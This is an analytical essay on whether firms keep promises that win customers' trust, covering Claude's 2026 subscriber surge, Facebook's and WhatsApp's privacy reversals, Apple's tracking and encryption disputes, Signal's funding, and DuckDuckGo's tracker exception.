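*Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Claude's rise in the App Store to suggest that Anthropic's mission and market may be better aligned than critics had assumed. The timing of the rise supports the view that the dispute had some effect, but it is much less clear that people moved to Claude because they trusted Anthropic to keep its promises.

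Claude was also becoming more useful. Anthropic released a productivity tool, Claude Cowork, in January and a feature that let Claude operate a computer in March. According to the TechCrunch article, Claude Cowork and the company's programming tool, Claude Code, attracted subscribers. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) places the steepest rise in new subscribers between late January and the end of February. Nearly all of that period came before OpenAI's deal, although it included news of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

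Advertising had already helped Claude climb the US App Store rankings. Claude ranked 124th on 28 January, according to Lee. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it was 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and entered the top ten after them. Anthropic's advertising spending in early 2026 was 1,184% higher than a year earlier, and OpenAI's had risen by more than 800%, according to Huang. The Super Bowl advertisements attacked the use of advertising in ChatGPT, so any customers they won may have come partly for reasons of trust. Subtracting the effect of advertising could therefore also remove some of the effect of trust.

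News coverage can bring in people who had never heard of a product, whatever they think of its maker. Lee found that US downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9% around the same time, compared with a usual average daily rise of 2%. Some of those people may have been leaving ChatGPT, and others may have been reading more about chatbots.

A later episode might have helped show whether publicity or trust was attracting customers. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its most powerful models over a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The story cast doubt on Anthropic's safety, so if it also brought in customers, publicity would look like the better explanation. The Next Web thought the episode had probably helped Anthropic, but the card data it reported ended in mid-May, so the data can't show whether the episode brought in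 customers.

Politics is probably the hardest influence to remove. QuitGPT presented its boycott as a way to punish companies that worked with President Trump and US immigration enforcement. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an argument that cites a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund. A user could leave ChatGPT for political reasons without having any view on whether OpenAI keeps its word. Trump's supporters might also have avoided Claude after he called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company".

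Price probably mattered little in the first weekend, because both chatbots had free versions. The effort of switching may have mattered more. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing a user's stored memories from other services, which Lee thought might have helped people move. Even so, Apptopia found that 86% of American users regularly used only one chatbot app in the spring. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, which means many of them kept using it.

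### Do business customers behave differently?

Leaving an AI company is harder for a business than for a consumer, who can delete an app in seconds. The business may have built software around a model, trained its staff to use it and signed a contract. But it also has more to lose than a consumer if the supplier mishandles its data, and it can afford to investigate the supplier.

The dispute over data retention showed that businesses will hold back from using a new model, but they did so to protect their own information rather than to protect other people.

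Customers' concern about price limits how much suppliers can charge for trust. Holmes, in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions*, reports that some companies buying chatbots for their workers had started looking for the cheapest. At the payments company Ramp, the share of customers that spent money on AI products fell from 42.5% to 42% in a month. A drop that small could have many causes and does not show what those companies thought about trust.

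The Pentagon dispute gave some businesses a reason to avoid Anthropic while consumers were rewarding it. *Pathways to AGI* explains that the government's threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk could have stopped companies with government contracts from working with it. A defence contractor might have admired Anthropic's refusal and still chosen OpenAI. Business sales after February therefore reflect the government's pressure as well as customers' opinions.

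Surveys of why businesses choose a supplier could help if they specified what "trust" means. A buyer may trust a model to calculate correctly but have no opinion on whether its developer would delay a dangerous one. A better survey would ask buyers to choose between imaginary offers that differed in price, accuracy, data protection and safeguards for the public. Their choices would show how much of one they would give up for another. *What is privacy worth* cites a study by Hann and colleagues that used this method to value a set of website privacy protections at about $30 to $45 for American participants. But people can overstate what they would pay when a purchase is imaginary, so researchers would still need to compare the answers with real contracts.

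### What would isolate the effect of trust

The cleanest test would be to tell one random group of customers about a verified breach of a promise and another about something unrelated, while offering both the same model at the same price. The difference in their renewal rates over the next year would measure the effect of learning about the breach. This would work only for a breach that few people had heard of, and the company would have little reason to cooperate.

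Failing that, researchers could use a company's own account records to count how many people closed accounts or cancelled subscriptions each day and how many came back, and compare both numbers with the same weeks in other years. If customers left at similar rates in Republican and Democratic areas, politics would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also compare customers who already used a rival with those who would have had to start over with one.

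Until such data exist, any estimate of how many customers leave is very rough. Suppose the whole 2% week-on-week fall in ChatGPT's US daily users came from people who left permanently because they no longer trusted OpenAI. If a breach drove away the same share of a company's customers, the company would need a yearly profit of $540 per customer to justify keeping a promise that costs $10 per customer a year. The true share could be higher among subscribers, or after a clearer breach of a promise about customers' own data. It could also be lower, since some of the people who stopped using ChatGPT that week may have come back the next.

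## Why did Facebook and WhatsApp reverse the privacy promises that won them users?

Facebook and WhatsApp both attracted users by promising more privacy than their competitors, and both later withdrew much of what they had promised without collapsing as a result. The boycott of ChatGPT gave customers a few months to react, but each of these histories covers more than ten years, which is long enough to compare how a company treats a promise while it is competing for users and after it has won them.

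### Privacy as a reason to choose Facebook

When Facebook opened to students in 2004, its main rival was MySpace, which had 5 million users at the end of that year to Facebook's 1 million. By 2006 MySpace had 100 million and Facebook had 12 million, and dozens of other networks were competing with them. The networks were free, so they couldn't compete by lowering prices. Drawing on experience as a digital advertising executive, Srinivasan (2019) argues in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* that they competed on quality instead, and that privacy was a crucial part of quality.

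Anyone could join MySpace, and by default anyone could read a member's profile. Journalists linked this openness to sexual assaults and murders. Facebook admitted only people with a university email address, and by default it showed a profile only to the member's friends and classmates. Defaults mattered because hardly anyone changed them. In a 2005 study of more than 4,000 students on Facebook, only 1.2% had changed their privacy settings.

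Facebook's early privacy policy took a few minutes to read and promised, "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information". A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer so it can recognise the computer later. A company can read only its own cookies, and only when the visitor's browser contacts its server. To follow people around the web, Facebook therefore had to persuade other websites to include its code, which would make visitors' browsers contact Facebook too.

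Leaving Facebook was easy in those years, since users had not yet built up much there and the alternatives were free. But people also had reasons other than privacy to join. Srinivasan mentions Facebook's design, its insistence on real names and its strategy of starting with colleges. The university rule kept strangers out, but it also put a student's classmates all in one place, and it is hard to say which attracted more people.

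### Retreats under pressure

Facebook first tried to track people on other websites in November 2007, with an advertising product called Beacon. If someone rented a film from Blockbuster's website, for example, a pop-up offered to announce it on their Facebook page, and Facebook published the announcement unless they clicked "No, Thanks". A Facebook executive told *The New York Times* that the company received no information about people who declined. Hours later, the security researcher Stefan Berteau showed that Facebook did receive this information, and that Beacon also reported on people who had logged out or had never joined Facebook. Facebook soon confirmed this.

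A petition against Beacon gathered 50,000 signatures within days, and the retailer Overstock withdrew from the programme. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologised a month after the launch and let users turn Beacon off. Facebook later closed it. At the time, Facebook had nearly 50 million users and MySpace had about twice as many. Leaving Facebook had become harder because people already shared more family photos there than on any other social network, but they could still choose from several large networks.

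Randall Rothenberg, who led the online advertising industry's trade association, wrote that Beacon's failure proved consumers could police the internet better than regulators.

In 2009 Facebook went further and promised its users a vote on future changes to its privacy policy, though the vote would bind the company only if 30% of all users took part. Zuckerberg said this meant the company "can't just put in a new terms of service without everyone's permission". The promise sounded credible because Facebook seemed to be giving up the power to rewrite it.

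The Like button, introduced in April 2010, gave Facebook much of the access it had sought with Beacon. Websites wanted the button because it brought them visitors, and more than 50,000 added Facebook's new tools in the first week. Each button loaded from Facebook's server, so Facebook could see which article someone was reading even if that person never clicked the button.

MySpace, still a rival although it had stopped growing in 2008, tried to win over worried users by offering stronger privacy controls. AOL was about to sell or close Bebo, another large network. Facebook said it did not use data from the Like buttons on other websites for advertising. When the Dutch researcher Arnold Roosendaal found that the buttons also tracked people without Facebook accounts, the company called this a bug and said it had stopped. In September 2011 the security specialist Nik Cubrilovic found that Facebook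 could still identify members who had logged out, and the company promised to remove their ID numbers from the cookies that remained after logout.

Facebook retreated much less here than it had over Beacon. It kept its code on other websites and promised only to limit how it used the data. Beacon's pop-up had made the tracking obvious, but people could detect a Like button sending data to Facebook only by examining the traffic, and even then they could not see how Facebook used the data.

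### The end of the vote and the start of tracking for advertising

By late 2012 Facebook had more than a billion users and had sold shares to the public. It proposed to abolish users' right to vote on policy changes, and let them vote on the proposal. About 589,000 people took part, and 88% opposed the changes. Facebook ignored the result, which would have been binding only if roughly 300 million people had voted, about 500 times as many as did. Some users complained that Facebook had not told them about the vote or how to take part.

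Google's social network, Orkut, was still open in 2012, but Facebook bought Instagram that year. A member who left Facebook could lose contact with friends and relatives who used no other network.

In June 2014 Facebook announced that it would target advertising using the browsing data its code collected on other websites. Its rival Orkut was about to close. Srinivasan writes that MySpace and dozens of other early rivals had already left the market, though a footnote in the same article lists two of them, hi5 and BlackPlanet, as still in business. Neither was a realistic substitute for a network of more than a billion people.

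Other websites had come to depend on Facebook too. About 30% of the million most visited sites carried its code, and many relied on it to bring in readers or log them in. In 2007, Overstock could abandon a new advertising experiment at little cost, but by 2014, a site that removed Facebook's code could lose part of its revenue.

Users could ask not to see ads based on the new tracking, but they could not opt out of the tracking itself. Many installed ad blockers. In August 2016 Facebook found a way around them on desktop computers, which by one estimate had earned it $709 million by mid-2017. Rothenberg, who had praised consumers for defeating Beacon, applauded Facebook for this.

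### Did competition enforce the promise?

Srinivasan compares Facebook's attempts to track people on other websites in 2007 and 2014. In 2007, when users had other social networks to join, Facebook backed down. In 2014, when they no longer did, it went ahead. On this view, Facebook used its monopoly to impose tracking. It could not easily raise its price above zero, so it lowered the quality of its product instead. In a 2018 survey, Facebook's customer satisfaction score was lower than almost every American airline's, yet it kept gaining users.

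Srinivasan adds that the promise helped create the monopoly. Each new member makes a social network more useful to everyone else, which economists call a network effect. An early lead can therefore become permanent, so a company that gains its lead through a false promise may keep it after people discover the truth.

The sequence of events fits this argument, but other things also changed between 2007 and 2014. Facebook went public, and its code spread to millions of websites, which made tracking far more valuable. Facebook would have been more tempted to break its promise even if MySpace had remained strong.

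Facebook collected the data even while it was still competing with rivals, and changed particular practices only after researchers exposed them. There is also little sign that users left in large numbers over Beacon. By mid-2008 Facebook was gaining about half a million users a day. The company may have feared that users would leave, but the petition, the lawsuits and the loss of business partners could have been enough to make it retreat.

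The economist Joshua Gans replied to Srinivasan in Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* He agreed that competition gives people more privacy if they value it, and that a dominant company may reduce privacy when it gains more from doing so than it loses from customers leaving. But he doubted that competition law was the right remedy, because consumer protection and contract law already deal with broken promises, and young companies need some freedom to change their plans. He also asked whether breaking up Facebook would make any of the resulting companies more private.

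The last objection matters most for a company competing on trust. More companies help only if at least one offers what customers want and can attract enough of them. This is hard for a more private social network because a user who prefers it gains little by joining unless friends join too. Snapchat became popular partly by making messages disappear, but most of its users also used Facebook. It also earned much less from advertising. By 2017 Facebook took in $17.07 per user in the United States and Canada, compared with Snapchat's $1.81 in North America, although people spent less time on Snapchat.

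### What the courts have decided

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, sued Facebook. It argued that the company had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking" (services for keeping up with friends). Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had barely supported its monopoly claim, but he allowed a revised one to proceed in 2022. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he ruled for the company, now called Meta, on 18 November 2025 after a six-week trial.

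Judge Boasberg explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the FTC had to prove Meta holds a monopoly now, not that it held one in the past. Only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, is spent looking at content from friends. They mostly watch videos, many from strangers, as they do on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors and found that Meta had no monopoly.

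Boasberg's ruling does not settle whether Facebook had a monopoly when it began using its tracking data for advertising in 2014. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes him as accepting that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 and even 2020. Because the FTC's case concerned Facebook's purchases of other companies, he also did not have to decide whether breaking a privacy promise could violate competition law.

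Meta has not restored its promise not to track people, even if Boasberg is right that it now faces strong competition. TikTok wins users by studying their behaviour to choose videos for them, which puts pressure on Meta to recommend better videos but not to collect less data. Competition pushes companies to improve the qualities they compete on, which may no longer include privacy.

Evidence from the trial also raises doubts about how many people would have left Facebook in 2014 for a good alternative. In one experiment, Facebook showed no advertisements to a small group of users, who then spent only 7% more time on it. In Europe, where regulators require Meta to offer versions without advertisements, fewer than one user in 10,000 has bought a subscription, which costs €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps. These figures measure dislike of advertising rather than of tracking, and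 people may resent paying for something Facebook once promised them for free. Still, the figures suggest that many users care too little to pay even a modest price.

### WhatsApp's promise and its sale

WhatsApp's original source of income suited its privacy promise. Jan Koum and Brian Acton launched the messaging app in 2009 and charged users $1 a year after a free first year, according to Fortune (2025). In a 2012 post that Gruber (2025) quotes, Koum wrote that they refused to sell advertising because companies that sold it had their engineers collect and analyse people's personal data. Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) notes that WhatsApp gave new users a link to its explanation. Koum also kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!", as Sequoia Capital, which invested in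 WhatsApp, recalled.

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. The privacy group EPIC (2014) asked the FTC to block the sale, warning that Facebook uses data from the companies it acquires. WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum responded in *Setting the record straight* that WhatsApp would remain independent and that "Our principles will not change", and he called speculation to the contrary irresponsible. He was more careful about data, writing that WhatsApp did not collect users' birthdays, home addresses or locations and had "no plans to change that". According to the law firm Hunton, an FTC official wrote to both companies about their duty to honour their privacy statements.

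WhatsApp dropped its $1 fee in January 2016. It had nearly a billion users by then, and said the fee was too difficult to collect because many of them had no bank card, Fortune (2016) reported. The explanation was reasonable, but dropping the fee also meant giving up the income that had made advertising unnecessary.

Seven months later, WhatsApp announced that it would connect users' phone numbers with Facebook's systems, partly so that Facebook could show them more relevant ads. It would also share details of people's phones and when they had last used WhatsApp (Meyer, 2016). Existing users who accepted the new terms had 30 days to opt out (DW, *WhatsApp to share user numbers with Facebook*, 2016). EPIC (2016) complained to the FTC about the use of data that WhatsApp had already collected. WhatsApp said it still would not give phone numbers to advertisers. It had also introduced end-to-end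 encryption, which stops WhatsApp, Facebook and anyone else except the sender and recipient from reading a message.

The founders were still at the company when this happened. They left in 2017 and 2018, so their departure cannot explain the first reversal.

The largest user revolt came in January 2021, when WhatsApp told people to accept new terms by 8 February or lose access. Many thought Facebook was about to read their private messages, although the changes mainly concerned messages to businesses. Downloads of the rival apps Signal and Telegram surged. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May and later dropped its threat to restrict the accounts of people who refused, but it kept the new terms.

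In June 2025, Meta's *Helping You Find More Channels and Businesses on WhatsApp* (2025) announced advertisements in the Updates tab, which contains public channels and Status, where people share temporary posts. WhatsApp said that 1.5 billion people used the tab every day, so many people had evidently kept using the app despite the earlier revolt. Meta kept advertisements out of personal chats, which remained encrypted, and said it did not use their contents for advertising. The commentator M.G. Siegler thought Meta might not have broken any agreement but was "absolutely shattering the spirit of the early company".

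### What the buyer paid for

The price Facebook paid for WhatsApp helps explain why the app's original business model was unlikely to last. Sequoia Capital wrote that WhatsApp had 32 engineers, one for every 14 million active users, which implies about 450 million users. Facebook therefore paid roughly $42 per user. At a 10% discount rate, a fee of $1 a year is worth only $10 today, even if every user pays forever and the service costs nothing to run. Even divided among the billion users WhatsApp had two years later, the price was $19 per user.

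Facebook may have paid for WhatsApp partly to remove a threat. The FTC argued that Facebook feared WhatsApp would build its own social network. If that wasn't part of the reason, Facebook must have expected to earn much more from each user than Koum and Acton had been willing to charge.

Users had reason to trust WhatsApp's founders, who had turned down advertising revenue for years. But a sale gives control to a new owner who may not share the founders' dislike of advertising, while users stay because their contacts are there. Koum may have been sincere in his 2014 blog post, but he was making a promise about decisions that Facebook would soon control, and the post gave users little power to hold Facebook to it.

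### Why the promises were easy to withdraw

Facebook's income increasingly depended on breaking its promise. Advertising provided more than 98% of its revenue in 2017, and its finance chief acknowledged that having less data about users reduced revenue. WhatsApp could keep its promise and still make money while it charged a fee, but once it dropped the fee, advertising became a much more obvious source of income.

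Users who objected did not necessarily leave, because switching was difficult. Installing Signal takes a minute, but it is little use for talking to a relative who has only WhatsApp. Someone may install a rival in protest and still use WhatsApp every day, just as someone who downloads Claude may keep using ChatGPT.

Both companies could also change their promises without anyone else's agreement. Facebook held a vote, but the result didn't bind it because turnout fell below a threshold Facebook had set. WhatsApp asked each user to tap "Agree", so users could refuse the new terms but had no say in what they were.

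WhatsApp's encryption has outlasted its ban on advertising. Removing encryption would require changing software that outside experts can examine, whereas WhatsApp could introduce advertising just by announcing it. Encryption also costs Meta less than the ban did, because Meta can sell advertisements in the Updates tab without reading anyone's messages. It is hard to know which reason has mattered more.

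AI companies have a weaker hold on consumers than Facebook did, because a chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends use it. That could change as assistants store years of personal history. Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of advertising resembles Koum's, because both companies had another source of income when they made their promises. Customers can better judge whether Anthropic will keep its pledge by whether subscriptions and business sales continue to cover its costs than by how strongly its founders dislike advertising.

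## Why have Apple and Signal kept more of their privacy promises?

Facebook needed data about its users because it sold advertising. Apple makes most of its money from devices. In the year to September 2025, products such as the iPhone brought in about $307 billion of its $416 billion in revenue. Apple can profit from a phone without knowing which websites the owner visits, so it gives up less than Facebook would by promising not to collect that information.

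Under the formula for customers who notice a breach but may not leave, a company that earns more from each customer has reason to keep its promise even if fewer of them would leave. Suppose an iPhone owner brings in a profit of $100 a year, and exploiting the owner's data would add $10. At a discount rate of 10%, keeping the promise pays if at least 10% of customers would leave after a breach. For an advertising company that earns $10 a year per user without the data and could earn another $10 with it, keeping the promise pays only if at least 55% would leave. Both companies would gain the same $10 a year per customer by using the data, but Apple would lose ten times as much profit with each customer who left.

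Apple has marketed itself heavily on privacy. In January 2019 it put up a billboard in Las Vegas that read "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone." Its privacy record since then is better than Facebook's, but falls short of what the billboard promised.

### Asking before tracking

Advertisers want to know which advertisements lead to sales, so they need to recognise the same person in different apps. Each iPhone had a number for this purpose, which apps could read unless the owner found the setting that turned it off. Since Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) on 26 April 2021, apps have had to show a pop-up asking for permission to read the number, and owners can block these requests altogether.

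Suppose someone taps an ad for a game, installs it and spends $20. *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) explains that if the player allows tracking, the developer can credit the $20 to that ad. Otherwise the developer cannot share a tracking identifier with the ad network.

Estimates of how many people agree to be tracked vary widely. The analytics firm Adjust found that 16% agreed in May 2021 and 25% a year later, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. AppsFlyer, a competitor, reported at least 41% soon after the launch, so the two firms must be counting differently. IT Brief UK reports that AppsFlyer's 2025 figures were 47% in Germany and just under 51% in France. Even on the higher estimates, about half of users refused. Refusing took one tap and was free, whereas hardly any Europeans pay for Facebook without advertisements.

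ATT did not end tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared apps before and after the change and found that Apple blocked the advertising number, but that many apps still collected other details that can help identify a phone. Apple's software can withhold the number, while its ban on other methods depends on catching developers who break it.

### Who paid for Apple's promise?

Meta said in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that after the change, the share of viewers who clicked on Meta advertisements aimed at likely buyers fell by 37%. Online shops moved some of their spending to Google, but those that had relied heavily on Meta still lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to those that had relied on it less. Small firms bore most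 of the losses.

Advertising companies had also predicted serious harm to the supply of apps, but this harm mostly did not happen. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) found in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that the number of apps in Apple's store fell at first but soon recovered.

Apple bore few of these losses, so ATT is weak evidence that it would give up its own revenue for privacy. Apple may even have gained, because it sells ads in its App Store and did not use the same pop-up for them. CPO Magazine's *150 Million Euro Antitrust Fine for Apple Over App Tracking Tool* explains that a separate "Personalized Ads" setting controls how Apple uses its own data.

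France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over the way it had carried out App Tracking Transparency (ATT) between April 2021 and July 2023. The regulator accepted ATT's aim, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*. But it found the rules "artificially complex" for other companies' apps and especially hard on small publishers, according to LexBlog's *French Competition Authority Fines Apple €150 Million* (2025). Users had to refuse tracking only once but often had to agree to it twice, because Apple's pop-up did not satisfy European privacy law and the app had to show another.

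Capital Brief's *Apple hit with €150m fine over tracking system* reported that the fine was the first anywhere over ATT and that the regulator did not order specific changes. Apple appealed, and the court had not ruled on the substance by April 2026. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 on similar grounds, and Germany's has also investigated the company.

Apple can reasonably argue that using data from its own store is less intrusive than letting hundreds of companies combine their data, but that doesn't explain why other companies' apps had to ask users for consent twice. App Tracking Transparency (ATT) gave iPhone owners real protection, but Apple chose a form of it that mostly cost its competitors money.

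### When Apple's own revenue was at stake

Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's browser, according to documents from the US government's monopoly case against Google. Apple had roughly 2 billion devices in use, so this came to about $10 per device, the same as the temptation in the invented example above. Apple therefore earns a great deal from a company that makes its money through targeted advertising.

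In 2018 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, defended taking payments from Google to make it the default search engine in Safari. He said that Google's search engine was the best and that Safari had features to limit tracking. Users can also choose another search engine, so the payments don't break a specific promise. But few people change a default, and a company that put privacy ahead of revenue would have chosen differently.

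### When the public found out

Six months after the Las Vegas billboard went up, *The Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors were listening to Siri recordings to check how well it worked. Siri sometimes switched on by mistake, so the contractors heard medical conversations and couples having sex. Apple suspended the programme within days. It later apologised, stopped keeping recordings by default and let its staff review them only if the user had agreed.

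Apple's customers eventually won a settlement, but only after a contractor told a journalist something customers could not have discovered themselves. In the settlement, made public in January 2025, Apple agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $95 million to people whose devices had recorded them by accident. That was about nine hours of Apple's profit, so the embarrassment probably did more than the money to change its behaviour.

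Public pressure also stopped a plan that would have protected other people. In August 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on a customer's phone before they were uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with those of known images of child sexual abuse. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would look at the matching photos and could report the customer.

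More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, partly because governments might force it to search for other material, such as political images. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Customers and campaigners who wanted privacy got their way, but the victims in the photos were not Apple's customers and had no similar way to pressure it. Like the businesses that objected to Anthropic's data retention rule, these customers were defending their own privacy against a safeguard that mostly benefited others. The critics may well have been right about the dangers, but the case shows that keeping a promise to customers can mean doing less for other people.

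### When a government insisted

In mainland China, a company owned by a provincial government runs iCloud, and customers' photos and documents stay in the country. Apple moved the encryption keys there too in 2018, though it said that it alone controlled them. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple's support pages do not say whether Chinese accounts can use its strongest encryption. Apple complied with the Chinese government's demands. China, Hong Kong and Taiwan provided about 15% of its revenue in 2025, and most iPhones came from Chinese factories, so it had far more to lose by refusing than by disappointing customers who cared about privacy.

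Britain's government has also made Apple retreat. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups, photos and notes, so it can give this data to the police. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection (ADP) keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple can't read the data. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The order was a technical capability notice, which makes a company maintain the ability to help investigators. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that the company may not tell anyone about the notice.

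*The Washington Post* revealed the order in February, and Apple withdrew ADP from Britain later that month. British customers lost the option of end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups and photos. Another 15 kinds stayed end-to-end encrypted, as did Apple's messages and video calls. Apple said it had never built a back door into its products and never would. It kept that promise by no longer offering British customers the encryption that a back door would have bypassed.

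After American officials objected, the British government reportedly withdrew its first notice and issued a narrower one that covered only British users (Malwarebytes, *Apple battles it out again with the UK over encrypted iCloud access*, 2026). ADP remained available outside Britain. In August 2026 the campaign group Liberty (2026) disclosed that Apple had brought a second legal complaint.

On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the British government had given Apple a notice. It rejected the government's argument that admitting this would damage national security, but it has not decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, new British users still could not turn on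 ADP, and Apple had not set a deadline for existing users, who will have to turn it off to keep their accounts.

So far the government has prevailed within Britain. A spokesperson told Martin that elected governments and judges should make decisions about public safety, rather than "the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a serious argument, because a government that overrides a company's promise may be protecting people whom the company's customers don't think about. But the order was secret, so customers could not judge the argument for themselves.

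The design of ADP made it difficult for Apple to obey the order secretly. Apple says it cannot turn the feature off for existing users because they hold the keys. It would have to ask them to turn it off themselves or change the software on their devices. If Apple had held the keys, it could have complied without customers noticing.

### How Signal keeps so little

Signal, the messaging app that many people downloaded during the revolt against WhatsApp's new terms, takes this approach much further. WhatsApp uses Signal's encryption, so neither company can read its users' messages. Signal also avoids learning most other things a messaging company could know, such as who a user's contacts are, which groups they belong to and who is messaging them. It keeps encrypted messages only until it can deliver them.

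Signal's answers to courts are good evidence that it keeps little data about its users, because a false answer would be a crime. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight answers that it had published by November 2026. The first, from 2016, concerned two users. Signal could provide only the time each had registered and the date each had last connected.

In a later case, a grand jury in Washington asked for the same two facts about 37 phone numbers. Signal (2026) explains that seven of the numbers had no account, that it had nothing from the relevant period for another 24, and that it provided information on the remaining six. A court order also barred Signal from mentioning the request for a year, until lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union got the order changed. Signal can publish only the requests it is free to disclose, so its published list may be incomplete.

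Collecting less data can cost more. Apps commonly find a user's friends by uploading the user's contacts. Signal built a system that finds them without letting Signal see the contacts. At its peak, the system needed nearly 600 servers and cost more than $2 million a year, according to *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (Whittaker and Lund, 2023). Better algorithms and hardware later cut the number of servers to about ten. Signal also routes calls from strangers through its own equipment so that the caller can't learn the user's internet address. It spent about $1.7 million a year on bandwidth for calls.

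### Who pays for Signal?

Signal belongs to a non-profit foundation created in 2018. Its early funding included a loan from Brian Acton, the WhatsApp co-founder who kept advertising out of that app until he sold it to Facebook. Whittaker and Lund write that Signal has no investors to urge it to "sacrifice a little privacy" when money is short.

Money is sometimes short. The table uses tax filings published by ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation* and, for 2024, by Siviq.

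| Year | Donations (millions) | Total revenue (millions) | Expenses (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $17.6 | $19.4 | $13.5 |
| 2020 | $13.7 | $14.9 | $21.3 |
| 2021 | $9.9 | $12.8 | $33.1 |
| 2022 | $23.4 | $26.1 | $30.5 |
| 2023 | $22.7 | $35.8 | $35.8 |
| 2024 | $21.8 | $29.4 | $38.0 |

From 2020 to 2024 Signal spent about $40 million more than it took in. At the end of 2024 it had roughly $27 million in cash and investments, enough to cover about three years of losses at the 2024 rate. It also owed $33.8 million to its officers or directors, presumably Acton. Signal therefore depends on people continuing to donate. It is also small next to WhatsApp. It had 52 employees, and says many millions of people use its app.

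Non-profit ownership has not spread control of Signal widely. According to the filing, Acton is the foundation's only member, with the exclusive right to elect its directors and the power to remove them. But a charity cannot legally hand its profits to the people who run it. Acton could in principle steer Signal away from its mission, but he could not make a fortune by selling it as he did with WhatsApp.

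Acton co-founded both WhatsApp and the Signal Foundation, and the two apps use the same method of encryption. Under Meta, WhatsApp has kept its encryption but not its ban on advertising, whereas Signal has kept both. This suggests that technical design can protect the contents of messages under very different owners, while other promises depend more on who owns the company and how it earns money. However, Signal is much smaller and would earn far less from advertising, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.

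### When a supplier sets the limits

DuckDuckGo, a search company that sells itself on privacy, shows that a suitable source of income is not always enough to keep privacy promises. It chooses advertisements based on the current search, so it doesn't need a record of past behaviour. But it relies on Microsoft for many of its search results and advertisements.

In May 2022 the security researcher Zach Edwards found that DuckDuckGo's mobile browser, which the company advertised as blocking trackers, let some of Microsoft's trackers load on other companies' websites while blocking similar ones from Google and Facebook. Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, admitted that the company's contract with Microsoft required the exception.

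After about ten weeks of bad publicity, DuckDuckGo announced that the restriction no longer applied and that it would block Microsoft's trackers too. It kept a narrower exception that lets Microsoft measure whether someone who clicks an advertisement on DuckDuckGo then buys anything from the advertiser. The company also published its list of blocked trackers, which made its blocking easier for outsiders to check.

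Microsoft's power over a supply contract kept the exception in place until Edwards exposed it. Edwards could expose it because anyone with the right tools can see a browser's traffic. A similar exception on DuckDuckGo's own servers might have lasted much longer.

Signal also depends on larger companies, because its app runs on their operating systems. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026), Signal's president warns that AI assistants built into phones can read messages from the screen after Signal has decrypted them. Signal responded by blocking screenshots on Apple's latest iPhone software and, where it can detect them, screen captures by AI assistants on Android. But an assistant might still find the data in a phone's files, and Signal could not offer the same protection on Apple's Mac computers.

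### What could an AI company copy?

An AI company can make some promises easier to keep, such as keeping advertising out of its chatbot, by charging customers for its product as Apple does. But if it promises to hold back a dangerous model, it has to withhold the thing it sells. Apple can keep its promise not to exploit data and still sell its best phone. An AI company with several other profitable models could bear a delay more easily, but it would still lose sales.

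Signal's ownership would be hard to copy at the scale of a leading AI developer. Donations covered only about 57% of Signal's $38 million in expenses in 2024, while such a developer spends billions of dollars on computing. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money. A developer can't operate without investors the way Signal does, but it can still limit what they control.

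Technical design is easier to copy, at least for privacy. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* that he thinks the large AI companies could build something similar.

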